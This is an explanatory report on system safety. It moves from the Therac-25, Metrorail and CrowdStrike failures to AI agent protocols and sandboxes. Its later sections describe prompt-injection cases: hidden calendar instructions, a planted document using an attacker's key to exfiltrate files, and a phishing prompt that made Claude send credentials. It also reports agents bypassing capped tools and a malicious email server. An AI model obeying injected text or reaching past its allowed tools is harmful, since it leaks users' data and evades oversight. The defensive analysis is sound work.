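The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer patients with either electrons or X-rays. Its turntable carried separate equipment for each treatment, as Computing Cases' *System Safety* explains. Magnets spread the electron beam, while a foil turned a much more intense beam into X-rays. The intense beam could injure or kill a patient if the wrong equipment was in its path. Railway engineers had faced the same kind of problem with signals and points, and solved it with a mechanical interlock. The Therac-25's manufacturer, AECL, had also fitted hardware interlocks to its earlier machines and used software mainly for convenience. On the Therac-25, AECL removed many of the interlocks and made software almost wholly responsible for safety.

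Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, some of them fatal, according to *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993). *The Therac-25 Incidents* notes that an earlier model, the Therac-20, contained the same software error implicated in the deaths at Tyler, Texas, but that its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. Because the interlocks limited the harm without making the software more reliable, the error could go unnoticed on the older machine.

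In February 1987 AECL announced several changes, including a circuit that would detect an unsafe level of radiation and stop the beam after one pulse. Leveson and Turner describe the circuit as an independent protection against both hardware failures and software errors. AECL's reasons for having relied so heavily on software are less clear. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how the company developed and managed the software is incomplete.

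Better programming alone would not prevent most accidents of this kind. Leveson and Turner consider the Therac-25 unusual because it involved coding errors. They argue that most computer-related accidents result from mistakes in the requirements, such as omissions or conditions the designers mishandled. Ariane 5 is a good example, because its computer shut down exactly as the specification required. Thirty years after the Therac-25 accidents, Leveson reviewed the field in *The Therac-25* and found that where engineers still used hardware backups, software often controlled them, so the backups may not help when the software goes wrong.

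### A track circuit that missed a train

An interlock or an automatic brake also needs correct information about its surroundings. On 22 June 2009 a Washington Metrorail train ran into the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station and killed nine people, including the moving train's operator. The automatic control system had stopped detecting the stationary train. *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), by the NTSB, the US federal accident investigator, explains how the detection failed.

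Washington used an electronic track circuit, in which a transmitter sends a coded signal through the rails to a receiver. As in the older version, a train or a dead transmitter cuts off the signal and opens the relay, which stops any train behind. But the design did not protect against a false signal. At Fort Totten, the transmitter's amplifier produced stray pulses that reached the receiver through the metal equipment racks instead of the rails. The pulses were similar enough to the real signal to keep the relay closed while a train stood on the track.

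The fault began on 17 June, after technicians replaced a component mounted between the rails and raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%, well within its permitted range. For the next five days the circuit failed to detect almost every train. An undetected train received no speed command and began to brake, but other trains evidently kept enough momentum to roll into the next section, where the system detected them again. On 22 June a train entered the 738-foot faulty section at about 25 miles per hour because of congestion ahead, and stopped entirely within it. The system then sent the following train a command to travel at 55 miles per hour. Its operator applied the emergency brake, but a curve and a fence had hidden the stopped train until it was too late.

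The control centre received about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week, so many that the transit authority had classed them as minor and let the computer clear them automatically. The NTSB concluded that controllers could not have been expected to notice the important ones. After two near-collisions in 2005, the authority's engineers had devised a better test that would have found the Fort Totten fault, but none of the technicians investigators interviewed had heard of it.

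A fairly simple check could have caught the problem. If a train disappears from one section and does not appear in the next, it is probably still in the first. The authority already recorded the necessary data, but the program that set train speeds used only the latest readings. The NTSB recommended analysing the data in real time, so that the system would have a second way to detect a missing train.

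### When many systems fail together

Ariane 5 carried two inertial units so that it could survive the loss of one, but both failed for the same reason. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several systems fail together because they share a component or design. Suppose each of two units has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a flight. If their failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in a million. If they can fail only because of an error in their shared design, the chance is still 1 in 1,000, and a third identical unit would not reduce it.

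The same problem grows with the number of systems. Suppose a country has 1,000 systems, each of which fails on one day in 1,000. They could fail independently, or only when a component they all share fails.

| | Independent systems | Systems sharing one component |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no failures | 37% | 99.9% |
| Likely worst day in ten years | 6 or 7 failures | 1,000 failures |

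The two arrangements look equally safe on average, but the shared component looks safer in an ordinary month. It has about an even chance of running for nearly two years without any failure, so a long clean record is weak evidence that a shared component is safe.

Most real systems lie between these extremes. If *n* systems each fail with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two of them, the variance in the number of failures is

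*np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

With 1,000 systems and a correlation of only 0.01, the part in square brackets is about 11, so even a slight dependence on something shared makes the variance about 11 times as large. The larger variance matters most when harm rises faster than the number of failures. If one hospital loses its computers, ambulances can go to another, but not if every hospital in the region loses them at the same time.

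American seed companies created a dependence of this kind by accident. To produce hybrid corn, they had to pay workers to pull the tassels off the seed plants by hand so that the plants would not pollinate themselves. Plants with Texas male-sterile cytoplasm did not need this work because they produced no usable pollen. (Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and a corn plant inherits it from its mother.) Most of the seed came from parents with this same cytoplasm, although the crop did not look uniform. AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* quotes the plant scientist Art Hooker, who wrote in the spring of 1970 that breeders were using many different inbred lines, which made the hybrids genetically varied.

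In MPR's *Crop seeds, part 1* (1984), Don Duvick, the chief corn breeder at the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred, says breeders had not known that the Texas cytoplasm made corn susceptible to southern corn leaf blight. In 1970 a new race of the fungus destroyed about 16% of the US crop, a loss of about $8 billion in today's money, according to *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024). Uniformity may not have caused all of the loss. A commenter on *Blight is right* (2012), a blog post about the epidemic, points out that Florida's yields fell by similar amounts in 1977 and 1998, and that the weather contributed in 1970. But weather cannot explain why the fungus attacked plants with the Texas cytoplasm in particular.

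In *CyberInsecurity*, seven computer security specialists (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) used the same farming analogy to criticise Microsoft, whose Windows software made up 94% of US sales of consumer operating systems in 2002. They argued that spare computers are little help against a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, if all the machines share a flaw. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or critical industry. A trade association that had opposed Microsoft in its antitrust case published the paper, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

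Geer and colleagues, who did not oppose standards, wanted Microsoft to publish its interfaces so that different companies could write programs that worked together. By the same reasoning, every city could use the same hydrant thread and still buy hydrants from several manufacturers. This is probably the paper's most useful idea for anyone designing a standard, although a mistake in the shared interface would still affect every program that used it.

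Variety also has a drawback that the paper largely ignores. Suppose each of two operating systems independently has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can use. A company that runs both has a 19% chance of being exposed to at least one such flaw. It should still run both if it mainly fears losing all its computers at once, but one may be safer if a single break-in is enough to steal its customer records. Microsoft later tried to add variety within a single product by scrambling code in Windows Vista to make attacks harder to repeat. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Geer felt vindicated by the company's direction but thought the underlying risk had not changed.

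In July 2024 the shared component that failed was a security product, CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor. It runs partly in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike regularly updates the sensor with files of new rules for detecting attacks. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one type of rule, introduced that February, had 21 fields, while the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. Testers did not notice because their rules had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never looked up the missing value.

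On 19 July CrowdStrike released a rule that did require the 21st value. The program that checked new rules approved it, because CrowdStrike had built that program assuming the sensor would supply all 21. The sensor tried to read a value that did not exist, which crashed Windows on millions of machines worldwide, including computers at airlines, hospitals and banks.

CrowdStrike puts each new version of the sensor through Microsoft's certification tests, but those tests use the rule files that exist at the time, so the certificate was little evidence of how the sensor would behave with July's rules. CrowdStrike now tries new rule files on a small group of customers first, but it did not do so with July's file. If 10 machines out of 1,000 had received the file first, the crashes would probably have stopped at 10, because they began almost immediately. Gradual release is much less useful against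 a fault that stays hidden. The mismatch between 20 and 21 did no harm for five months, and farmers planted corn with the Texas cytoplasm for years before the new fungus arrived.

### One repair for everyone

The arithmetic leaves out a large advantage of shared designs, which is that one repair can reach everybody once someone understands a fault. Within three weeks CrowdStrike had prepared a corrected sensor for every affected version. If its customers had all used different products, each product could have had its own fault to find. Shared designs also help warnings spread. Six other American transit systems used the same make of track-circuit equipment as Washington, so the NTSB could tell each of them what to look for before they had an accident of their own. The manufacturer said it had not found the same kind of pulses on those systems.

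The corn blight lasted only one year. Weather may have helped end it, but NDSU's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects* credits seed from plants that lacked the Texas cytoplasm and that workers had to detassel by hand. Seed companies could recover quickly because they still had a different kind of corn to return to.

A repair can also exist without reaching the machines that need it. The Slammer worm spread in 2003 through a flaw for which Microsoft had issued a fix six months earlier. Geer and colleagues note that many owners did not know how to keep their machines up to date, and that operators of critical systems were afraid to install changes they had not tested. CrowdStrike replaced its faulty file in under an hour and a half, but machines that had already crashed could not start up to receive the replacement, so staff had to repair many of them by hand. It took until 29 July for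 about 99% of the sensors to come back online.

A shared design is a better choice when faults appear gradually and owners can install a repair before most systems fail. If a fault can disable every system in an hour, sharing a design is a poor choice even if that design is more reliable on average.

### Questions for a new standard

Developers of AI agents already share many tools and connecting programs, so a flaw in one of them can affect many agents. Before relying on a new standard, they and their customers could ask:

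- Who must adopt it before it becomes useful, and do the people who pay for it get the benefit?
- In what conditions did someone test it, and who has to repeat the tests when the product or its use changes?
- If the software makes the worst possible request, what stops the harm, and does that safeguard depend on the same software?
- How would staff discover that a monitor had stopped working? (Investigators in Washington laid a wire across the rails to imitate a train.)
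- How many systems can one update reach before anyone sees its effects?
- Can a system that has failed still receive a repair, and is there a different system to use in the meantime?

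## What do agent protocols and APIs fix, and what do they leave open?

Many of the connecting programs that agents share use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Without a common protocol, connecting each of 20 AI applications to each of 50 services would require 1,000 connectors. With MCP, each application and each service implements the protocol once, for a total of 70 implementations. The protocol's July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, although many are probably automatic.

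### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a user asks a desktop assistant to delete last year's draft contracts from a company's file store. The assistant contains a language model and a client that handles communication with other programs. An MCP server is a program that accepts requests for the file store and carries them out.

The client first requests a list of the server's tools. Under the final specification, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the inputs the tool accepts. For example, a tool named `delete_file` might have the description "Deletes a file" and a schema that requires a text input called `path`. The assistant passes this list to the model along with the user's request.

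The model cannot delete anything itself. It writes the name of a tool and the inputs, and the client turns them into a message. Without its identifying number and some details about the client, the message looks like this:

```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "delete_file",
            "arguments": {"path": "/contracts/2025/draft-03.docx"}}}
```

A server that controls access refuses any request without a valid access token, a string of characters that represents what the user has permitted. To get a token, the client opens a browser window where the user logs in to an authorisation server and approves the access. This procedure follows OAuth, a long-established standard that lets one program use an account on another without learning the password. A token covers certain scopes, such as reading or writing files. If the assistant's token covers only reading, the file server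 refuses the deletion and can name the missing scope. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) also requires each server to reject tokens meant for a different server, so a weather service that received the user's token could not use it to open the file store.

The server then checks the inputs, deletes the file and returns a result, usually text such as "Deleted draft-03.docx". If the path was wrong, it returns an error that the model can use to correct the call. Either way, the client adds the text to the model's input before the model chooses its next action. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call.

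### What the July 2026 version changed

In earlier versions of the Model Context Protocol, the client and server began with a handshake and opened a session, during which the server could keep a record of what the client had done. The version of 28 July 2026 removed both (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Each request now carries the information needed to process it, so any copy of the server can handle it.

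This also makes the agent's environment slightly more standard. Servers are no longer allowed to vary the list of tools between connections, except according to the user's permissions, and they should keep it in the same order. A developer who tests an agent over one connection therefore learns more about how it will behave over the next, although the operator can still change the tools at any time.

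A server that needs to remember something, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now gives the model an identifier to include in later calls. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Growing Up* (2026), a commentary from the industry body that hosts several agent standards, supports this change because people can see and log the identifier. It also warns that tool authors take on more responsibility. If the server doesn't check who is presenting an identifier, anyone who gets hold of a leaked one can open someone else's basket.

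The authorisation rules are stricter in their details. A client may use several authorisation servers, so it must now check which one sent a response if the response names its sender. It also must not reuse one authorisation server's credentials with another. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that none of these measures is new to OAuth. Authorisation itself remains optional. Jaiswal's (2026) migration guide, *MCP 2026-07-28*, written a week before the release, listed OAuth 2.1 as a requirement, but the final text only sets rules for those who choose to use it. The final text also tells servers to have "proper access controls" but doesn't define them, so a public server with no login can probably still comply.

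Schemas can now express conditions, so the online shop's refund tool could require a written reason for any refund above $20. Before, its author might have put that rule in the tool's description and relied on the model to follow it. Now the server can reject a request for such a refund if it doesn't include a reason, though a model that writes "customer request" every time will still pass the check.

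A less prominent change may matter more for safety. Requests sent over the web must now show the tool's name in a header, outside the body of the message. A company that routes all its agents' requests through one gateway can block `delete_file` for every agent by checking that header. The block is effective only if the agents have no other route to the files.

Akamai, which sells web security, says the new version of the protocol eliminates session hijacking and unsolicited prompts from servers, but this is true only where both client and server have upgraded. Sampling, a feature that lets a server request text from the client's model, will also keep working for at least a year. A server can now use it only while answering a client's request, but a malicious server can wait for a request and then send its prompt.

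### How a valid call can be the wrong one

MCP settles some questions about a tool call but not others.

| Question | What MCP provides |
|---|---|
| Is the message in the right form? | A fixed format, and a schema for each tool |
| Has the user permitted this kind of action? | Tokens and scopes, if the server uses them |
| Are the programs what they call themselves? | No check on the names they report |
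| Is the tool's description true? | A warning not to rely on unknown servers |
| Is the returned text safe to act on? | General instructions to check it |
| Does this call serve the user? | A recommendation to let a person refuse |

Suppose both parties signed a contract saved as `draft-03.docx` and nobody renamed the file. When an agent asks to delete it, the request has the right form, the user has permitted deletions and the server is genuine, but the company still loses a signed contract. A more detailed schema would not help, because nothing in the request shows that the contract was signed.

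Units cause a similar problem. If the model requests a refund of 50, meaning dollars, and the tool counts in cents, the customer receives 50 cents. If the model instead writes 5,000, meaning cents, and the tool counts in dollars, a $50 refund could become a $5,000 payment. A maximum in the schema would stop the large payment but not the small one.

The model chooses tools largely by their descriptions, which the server's developer writes. MCP also lets the developer label a tool, for instance as read-only or destructive. Clients must treat these labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that a server can label a tool as read-only and still delete the user's files. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a label it could not trust. There doesn't seem to be a good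 answer for unknown servers. The labels do help inside a company that runs its own servers, mostly by showing which calls need a confirmation prompt.

The returned text can also contain prompt injection, which is text that makes the agent follow someone else's instructions. This can happen even when every message is valid under the protocol. The March post describes a demonstration in which researchers hid instructions in a calendar event. The agent read the event through a calendar server, and its tool for running code gave the attacker a way to carry out those instructions.

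An agent can leak data even when none of its servers is faulty. The programmer Simon Willison identified three abilities that together allow data theft: reading private data, reading text from strangers and sending information out. An email search tool may be harmless until the user adds a second server that can post to the web. A company that approves servers one at a time can therefore approve every part of a dangerous combination. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) say that anyone who needs a guarantee against leaks should use network controls or a sandbox.

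### Protocols for other agents and for sandboxes

MCP connects an agent to tools, while other protocols connect agents to each other. The best known is Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025. Under Agent2Agent, an agent publishes a "card" that lists its skills and explains how to log in. A second agent can then send it a task, check on the work and collect the result.

An AI travel agent might ask a hotel's agent for a room under $200. An agent-to-agent protocol fixes how the two exchange the request and the booking, but it cannot show whether the hotel's agent offered its cheapest room. The agent that receives a task also keeps its tools and reasoning private. An agent that calls a tool chooses the exact action and inputs, but when it delegates a task, it leaves those choices to a system that someone else controls, so its owner has fewer places to set limits.

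OpenSandbox standardises how an agent obtains and uses an isolated workspace. Agentic AI Foundation's *The Sandbox as an Agent Primitive* (2026) describes two APIs. The agent uses the first to create, pause, copy and delete sandboxes, and the second to run commands and edit files inside them. The same requests work with Docker and Kubernetes, two common systems for running software in containers, though each carries them out in its own way.

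A shared protocol or API lets a developer change the underlying system without rewriting the agent. But two sandboxes that accept identical commands may isolate the agent differently, so a company still has to test the isolation of the one it uses.

### Do agents work better through APIs than through web pages?

Lù and colleagues' proposal for a web interface built for agents assumes that pages designed for people hold agents back. Early experiments supported this. SWE-agent (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo file-viewing and editing commands designed for a language model. It fixed 18% of 300 real software faults, against 11% with an ordinary command line. *Beyond Browsing* (2024) tested agents on copies of working websites, where access to APIs as well as pages raised the success rate from about 15% to 39%. Models have since improved so much that only the direction of these results is still useful.

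Later comparisons are less uniform. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025) compared agents on online shopping tasks. One agent browsed the pages, while the others used MCP, a search index built from the pages in advance, or NLWeb, which lets a site answer questions through an API. These three scored an average of 9 points higher than the browsing agent on F1, a score out of 100 that falls when an agent misses correct products or includes wrong ones. The gap was widest when the user stated the requirements clearly. All the agents, whichever interface they used, struggled with vague requests and with finding the cheapest product.

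*MCPWorld* (2025) found the opposite for agents that operate computer applications. Agents completed 70.65% of tasks using the screen, 53.23% using only MCP tools, and 75.12% using both. The tools may not have covered everything a person can do on the screen, whereas it is easier to provide tools for everything involved in searching a shop. But as tasks became longer, the success rate of the MCP-only agents fell by 23%, compared with 55% for the agents that used the screen. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) also found that adding MCP tools to screen control made most models more accurate and reduced the number of steps they took.

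*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), the newest comparison, has the clearest lesson for safety. It tested five models on one software task, using seven scaffoldings, the programs that run a model and pass it tools. In 21 runs with MCP tools attached, the researchers checked whether the agent kept to those tools, and it did in only six. Prompting the agents did not solve the problem, but removing the alternative to the MCP tools did.

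This was a single task, and agents that write software may be especially likely to use the command line. Still, the result suggests that if the online shop left its database password in a file the agent could read, the agent might well bypass the capped refund tool.

The MCP tools did not make the work more dependable in that study either. About 12.9% of the money spent on runs with MCP went to work the agents never completed, compared with 2.2% for the command line. All these studies measured success or cost, and none counted harmful actions. An agent that completes more tasks through an API may also make harmful changes more efficiently.

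### Flawed and malicious servers

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 working servers on the public internet. Of these, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without logging in, 29% relied on fixed keys, and about 30% used OAuth.

The first figure is probably less alarming than it sounds, because most of the open servers in the researchers' random sample were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's server intended for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 customer records, including names, telephone numbers and home or business addresses.

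Servers that required a login were not necessarily safe either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. The most common flaws involved dynamic client registration, which lets an unfamiliar client sign itself up automatically. They affected 96.6% of the servers, but the researchers had selected servers that offered this feature, so the rate among all OAuth servers must be lower. The July specification marks the feature for removal. Its preferred replacement identifies a client by a web address, where the authorisation server can look up the details the client has published.

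Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested how 414 public servers behaved in July 2026. Padilla found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting, including some that exposed databases or let outsiders reach a cloud provider's internal services. Padilla also reports that 91.8% of the servers lacked OAuth. Some of these may have used keys instead, as 29% of servers did in the earlier survey, so the share open to everyone may be lower.

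Padilla confirmed 464 servers in one scan, and 41.6% of them were gone three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers publish servers without a security review. The turnover also fits the earlier finding that many public servers are demonstrations. A better survey would weight each server by its number of users and the value of the data it gives access to, but neither study could do that. Both also missed servers that run on users' own computers.

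Some developers deliberately make their servers harmful. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported on postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email. It worked normally for fifteen versions, but the sixteenth secretly copied every message to an outside address. The agent's calls were valid and the emails arrived. A confirmation prompt would have shown the user the correct recipient and text, because the server added the extra address afterwards. Users who had inspected an earlier version would have had to inspect the new one to find the change.

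### Has a common protocol reduced the risk?

A shared protocol makes some mistakes easier to correct. When its maintainers tighten a rule about tokens, they can build the change into the standard software kits, and developers who update will receive it. Companies can monitor one kind of message instead of dozens. The common format also made the surveys possible, because researchers could send every server the same opening request. Attackers can send that request too, and a server that requires no login will return a list of its tools. A flaw in a popular software kit could also make thousands of otherwise unrelated agents fail in the same way.

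It is harder to tell whether agents would be safer without MCP, because developers would write their own connectors instead, and nobody has surveyed how secure those would be. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) made the comparison in a laboratory. It connected the same tools to three models from 2024, once through MCP and once through direct function calls, and used the same malicious text in both. Instructions hidden in documents or other data succeeded 47.8% of the time with MCP and 31.2% without it. Attacks that spread from one server's tools to another's succeeded 61.3% of the time with MCP and 19.7% without it.

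These results probably overstate the effect of the protocol itself. It isn't obvious why a different message format would make a model obey the same malicious text more often, so the two versions may have presented the text differently. Current models may also respond differently. The effect of combining servers is easier to explain, because more servers give the attacker more tools to misuse. Attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time with only the compromised server connected, and 78.3% of the time with four others connected as well.

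This suggests that MCP adds risk mainly by making it so easy to connect another server. Maloyan and Namiot also measured what happened when they restricted the flow of data between servers:

| Data passing between servers | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed if the user approves | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Forbidden | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Telling the model not to pass data between servers without the user's approval reduced the attack success rate only to 47.2%. Forbidding all such transfers worked much better, but the agents then failed at many legitimate tasks, such as reading a setting from a file and using it to query a database. A company can avoid some of this loss by giving each agent only the servers its job requires. For instance, an agent that prepares the payroll needs the staff database but rarely needs to read the open web.

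## How far does a sandbox limit what an agent can do?

A sandbox can stop an agent from getting around the online shop's capped refund tool, because it limits what the agent's programs can read, change or contact.

The most useful public account of sandboxes in practice is Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026), which covers three products that run on Claude models and describes several failures. Willison (2026), in a blog post of the same title, complains that companies seldom document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them.

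### Three kinds of isolation

Programs rely on the operating system's kernel to open files and make network connections. A process sandbox is a set of rules that the operating system applies to one program and everything that program starts. The rules might let the program write to only one folder and block all its network connections. The sandbox adds almost no delay, but the program still shares the kernel and much else with the rest of the computer.

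A container gives a program its own files and its own view of what is running, so the program can't see most of the computer. But a container normally shares the host computer's kernel, and a flaw in that kernel could let a program escape. Anthropic uses gVisor, which handles most of a program's requests in a separate layer so that few reach the host's kernel.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, run by a program called a hypervisor. Even a program that takes full control of the simulated computer must get through the hypervisor to reach the real one. Virtual machines are slower to start and need more memory.

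Anthropic uses all three:

| Product | Isolation | What the agent's code can reach | What the user must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Container on Anthropic's servers | Temporary files, for one session | Nothing |
| Claude Code | Process sandbox on the user's computer | Can read files, but writes only in the project folder; no network by default | Requests to go further |
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's computer | Folders the user has shared, and approved network destinations | Which folders to share |

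Anthropic chose the isolation partly based on what users could supervise. Most Claude Code users are developers, who can read a command and tell what it will delete. Cowork is for general office work, and its users may not understand the commands, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that did not depend on their approval.

Anthropic later moved two things out of Cowork's virtual machine. The first was the program that runs the agent's loop of observing and acting, because the whole product became unusable when the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the agent's code still runs inside. The second was the set of MCP servers installed on the user's computer, some of which need to work with databases there. Anthropic now treats these servers like any other software a user installs. The virtual machine therefore does not limit what they do, and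 an agent can cause harm through a badly designed server without leaving the sandbox.

### What the 93% figure means

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked the user before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests. Anthropic attributes this to people paying less attention to each request as they see more of them.

The figure alone does not prove this, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. It would be more useful to know how many harmful requests users refused. Still, few people read the hundredth prompt of the day as carefully as the first, and Anthropic noticed the problem within weeks of the product's release.

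Adding the process sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. The agent no longer has to ask before editing a file in the project folder, because the edit cannot affect anything outside it. This figure doesn't show how much safer the product became, because it measures interruptions rather than accidents. But the remaining prompts are mostly for actions that reach outside the sandbox, which are the ones most worth a person's attention.

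Experienced users let the agent proceed automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt it more often. This kind of supervision probably works well while they can follow what the agent is doing, but it will work less well when one person has ten agents running long commands at once.

### Why a limit on access can hold when other defences fail

Anthropic also offers a mode in which a second model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. It stops about 83% of the actions that overstep the agent's task. Training also helps agents resist prompt injection. In one test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on the first attempt, and 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. Even at a 0.1% success rate, an attack that reached 10,000 agents would succeed against about ten of them.

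In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher tested what happens when the harmful request comes from the user. The researcher emailed a colleague a prompt that looked like routine work and asked the colleague to run it. Among its steps was an instruction to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. (When the team discussed the prompt in the company's chat system, someone pointed out that other agents read those messages.)

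The 96% success rate comes from a single prompt, so it is weak evidence about phishing in general. The test does show that approval and training share a weakness, because both depend on someone or something recognising that a request is harmful. This request came from a legitimate user in ordinary language, and Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have followed the same instructions. A rule that blocked connections to unknown addresses would have stopped all 25 attempts, because it checks the address against a list regardless of the reason for the request.

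A gap in a fixed rule, however, lets the same request through every time, whereas a model that resists most attacks still gives some protection against an attack nobody expected. Anthropic therefore uses both fixed rules and the model's own resistance, but designs the environment first.

The rules must also apply before the agent's software reads anything untrusted. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that could be exploited before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, the program acted on settings in a downloaded project before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making the program ask first.

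### Files and credentials

Cowork lets users share a folder in three ways: read-only, read and write, or read and write without deleting. The third protects against an agent that deletes too much while tidying up. But an agent that can write to a file may be able to erase its contents, which is as bad as deleting it, so users still need backups. A shortcut inside a shared folder can also lead to a file outside it, so the software has to work out where the shortcut leads before it checks whether the agent may access that file.

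A credential is a password, key or token that gives access to an account. If it never enters the sandbox, no agent, attacker or careless user can copy it out. Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the computer's own password store and gives the virtual machine a temporary token with narrower permissions. If someone steals the token, Anthropic can cancel it without affecting the user's login.

This prevents the theft of credentials but not their misuse. If the online shop's refund service holds the database password, the agent can't reveal it but can still ask the service for a refund the customer should not get.

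### How data left through an approved domain

An allowlist is a list of the only permitted destinations or actions. Cowork's allowlist included the address of Anthropic's API, because the product cannot work without it. All outgoing traffic passed through a proxy, an intermediary program that checked each destination against the list.

An outside researcher reported a way to steal files despite this. A document planted by an attacker in the user's shared folder could contain hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

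The virtual machine and the proxy both worked as Anthropic had designed them to. The mistake was in the requirement, and Leveson and Turner considered flawed requirements the usual source of computer-related accidents. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a set of safe places to send traffic, but it now treats each entry as permission to use every function that the agent can reach at that address.

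An allowlist permits much more than its length suggests. A list of five addresses, each offering 40 kinds of request, permits 200 kinds of request, and many of them will work with any account whose key the agent has. The agent's permissions can also expand without anyone editing the list. If a documentation site on the list adds a form for public comments, the agent gains a way to publish text.

Anthropic fixed this by checking more than the address. A new proxy passes requests to the API only if they carry the token that Anthropic issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. Anthropic could do this because it controls both the product and the API. A company that lets its agents use someone else's website may have no comparable way to tell its own account from an attacker's.

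The original proxy was also a component Anthropic had built itself. The hypervisor, gVisor and the operating system's filters proved dependable across the three products. Anthropic concludes that companies should be wary of custom parts, because attackers and engineers have tested the established ones for years. This is a good argument for standard sandboxes, but if most companies adopt the same hypervisor, a serious flaw in it would affect all of them at once.

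### What isolation hides from security staff

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. When their security teams evaluated Cowork, they found that this software could detect that a virtual machine was running, but not which files the agent had opened or which commands it had run there.

Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs of these events afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not equivalent to live monitoring. Reading a log after a theft can help administrators explain it, but cannot stop it. They may not even notice the theft, because an agent that follows an attacker's instructions leaves a record of successful, authorised requests.

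A company could put monitoring software inside the virtual machine, but the agent might then be able to interfere with it. Monitoring from outside is harder to tamper with but shows less. The company may reasonably accept that loss of detail for an agent with no network access. If the agent can reach customer records and the internet, live monitoring may be more valuable than stronger isolation.

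### Working on a copy

A sandbox doesn't protect what is inside it. An agent in Cowork could still ruin every document in the folder the user shared. Branching deals with this by giving the agent a copy, called a branch, which the user can later keep or discard. OpenSandbox's copy request is one way to make a branch.

Copying everything would be slow, so many systems use copy-on-write. The branch shares the original data and stores only what the agent changes. If the agent edits 1 gigabyte of a 500-gigabyte database, the branch needs about 1 gigabyte of extra storage.

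The online shop could use a branch when an agent updates the prices of 10,000 products. Staff would compare the result with the original and throw the branch away if they found, for example, 300 products priced at zero. They would review one finished result instead of approving thousands of steps. If they kept the branch, they would have to combine it with any changes colleagues had made to the real database in the meantime.

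A branch also has to include everything the work depends on. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent running a Python program connected to a database. If the system copies only the database, the program may continue with outdated information about it. If it copies only the program, the agent's experiments change the real database.

Current databases handle this badly at scale. Ang and colleagues tested five of them on work that imitated agents exploring many alternatives, and none completed the benchmark. In one search of 1,000 steps, Neon completed 3% because it limits how many branches can exist at once, and DoltgreSQL completed 17% before the two-hour limit. Engineers designed these systems for people, who create a few branches and keep them for a long time. An agent that tries one change and waits for a review needs far less than the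 benchmark required, so today's databases may be adequate for the shop's price update.

Speed is probably a temporary problem. The researchers' tool saved the state of a file system in 66 milliseconds, regardless of its size, while a container system took 11 seconds to save 2 gigabytes. Actions that affect the outside world are a harder problem, because a branch can't contain the outside world.

| Action | Does discarding the branch undo it? | What could help |
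|---|---|---|
| Editing a document | Yes | A review before keeping the branch |
| Changing a database | Yes, if the branch includes the database | The same |
| Sending an email | No | Holding messages until the review |
| Paying a refund | No | A cap, or a delay before payment |
| Filing a tax return | No, though a correction may be possible | Leaving the final step to a person |
| Revealing a password | No | Keeping it out of the sandbox |

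Ang and colleagues suggest that outside services could offer versions of their interfaces that support branching, or that agents could practise on recorded or simulated responses. An agent can use recorded responses to rehearse a tax return, but they cannot show how the tax office will respond to the real one. Branching also does not protect confidentiality, since a copy of the customer database is as sensitive as the original. Ang and colleagues would combine branching with controls on where data may go.

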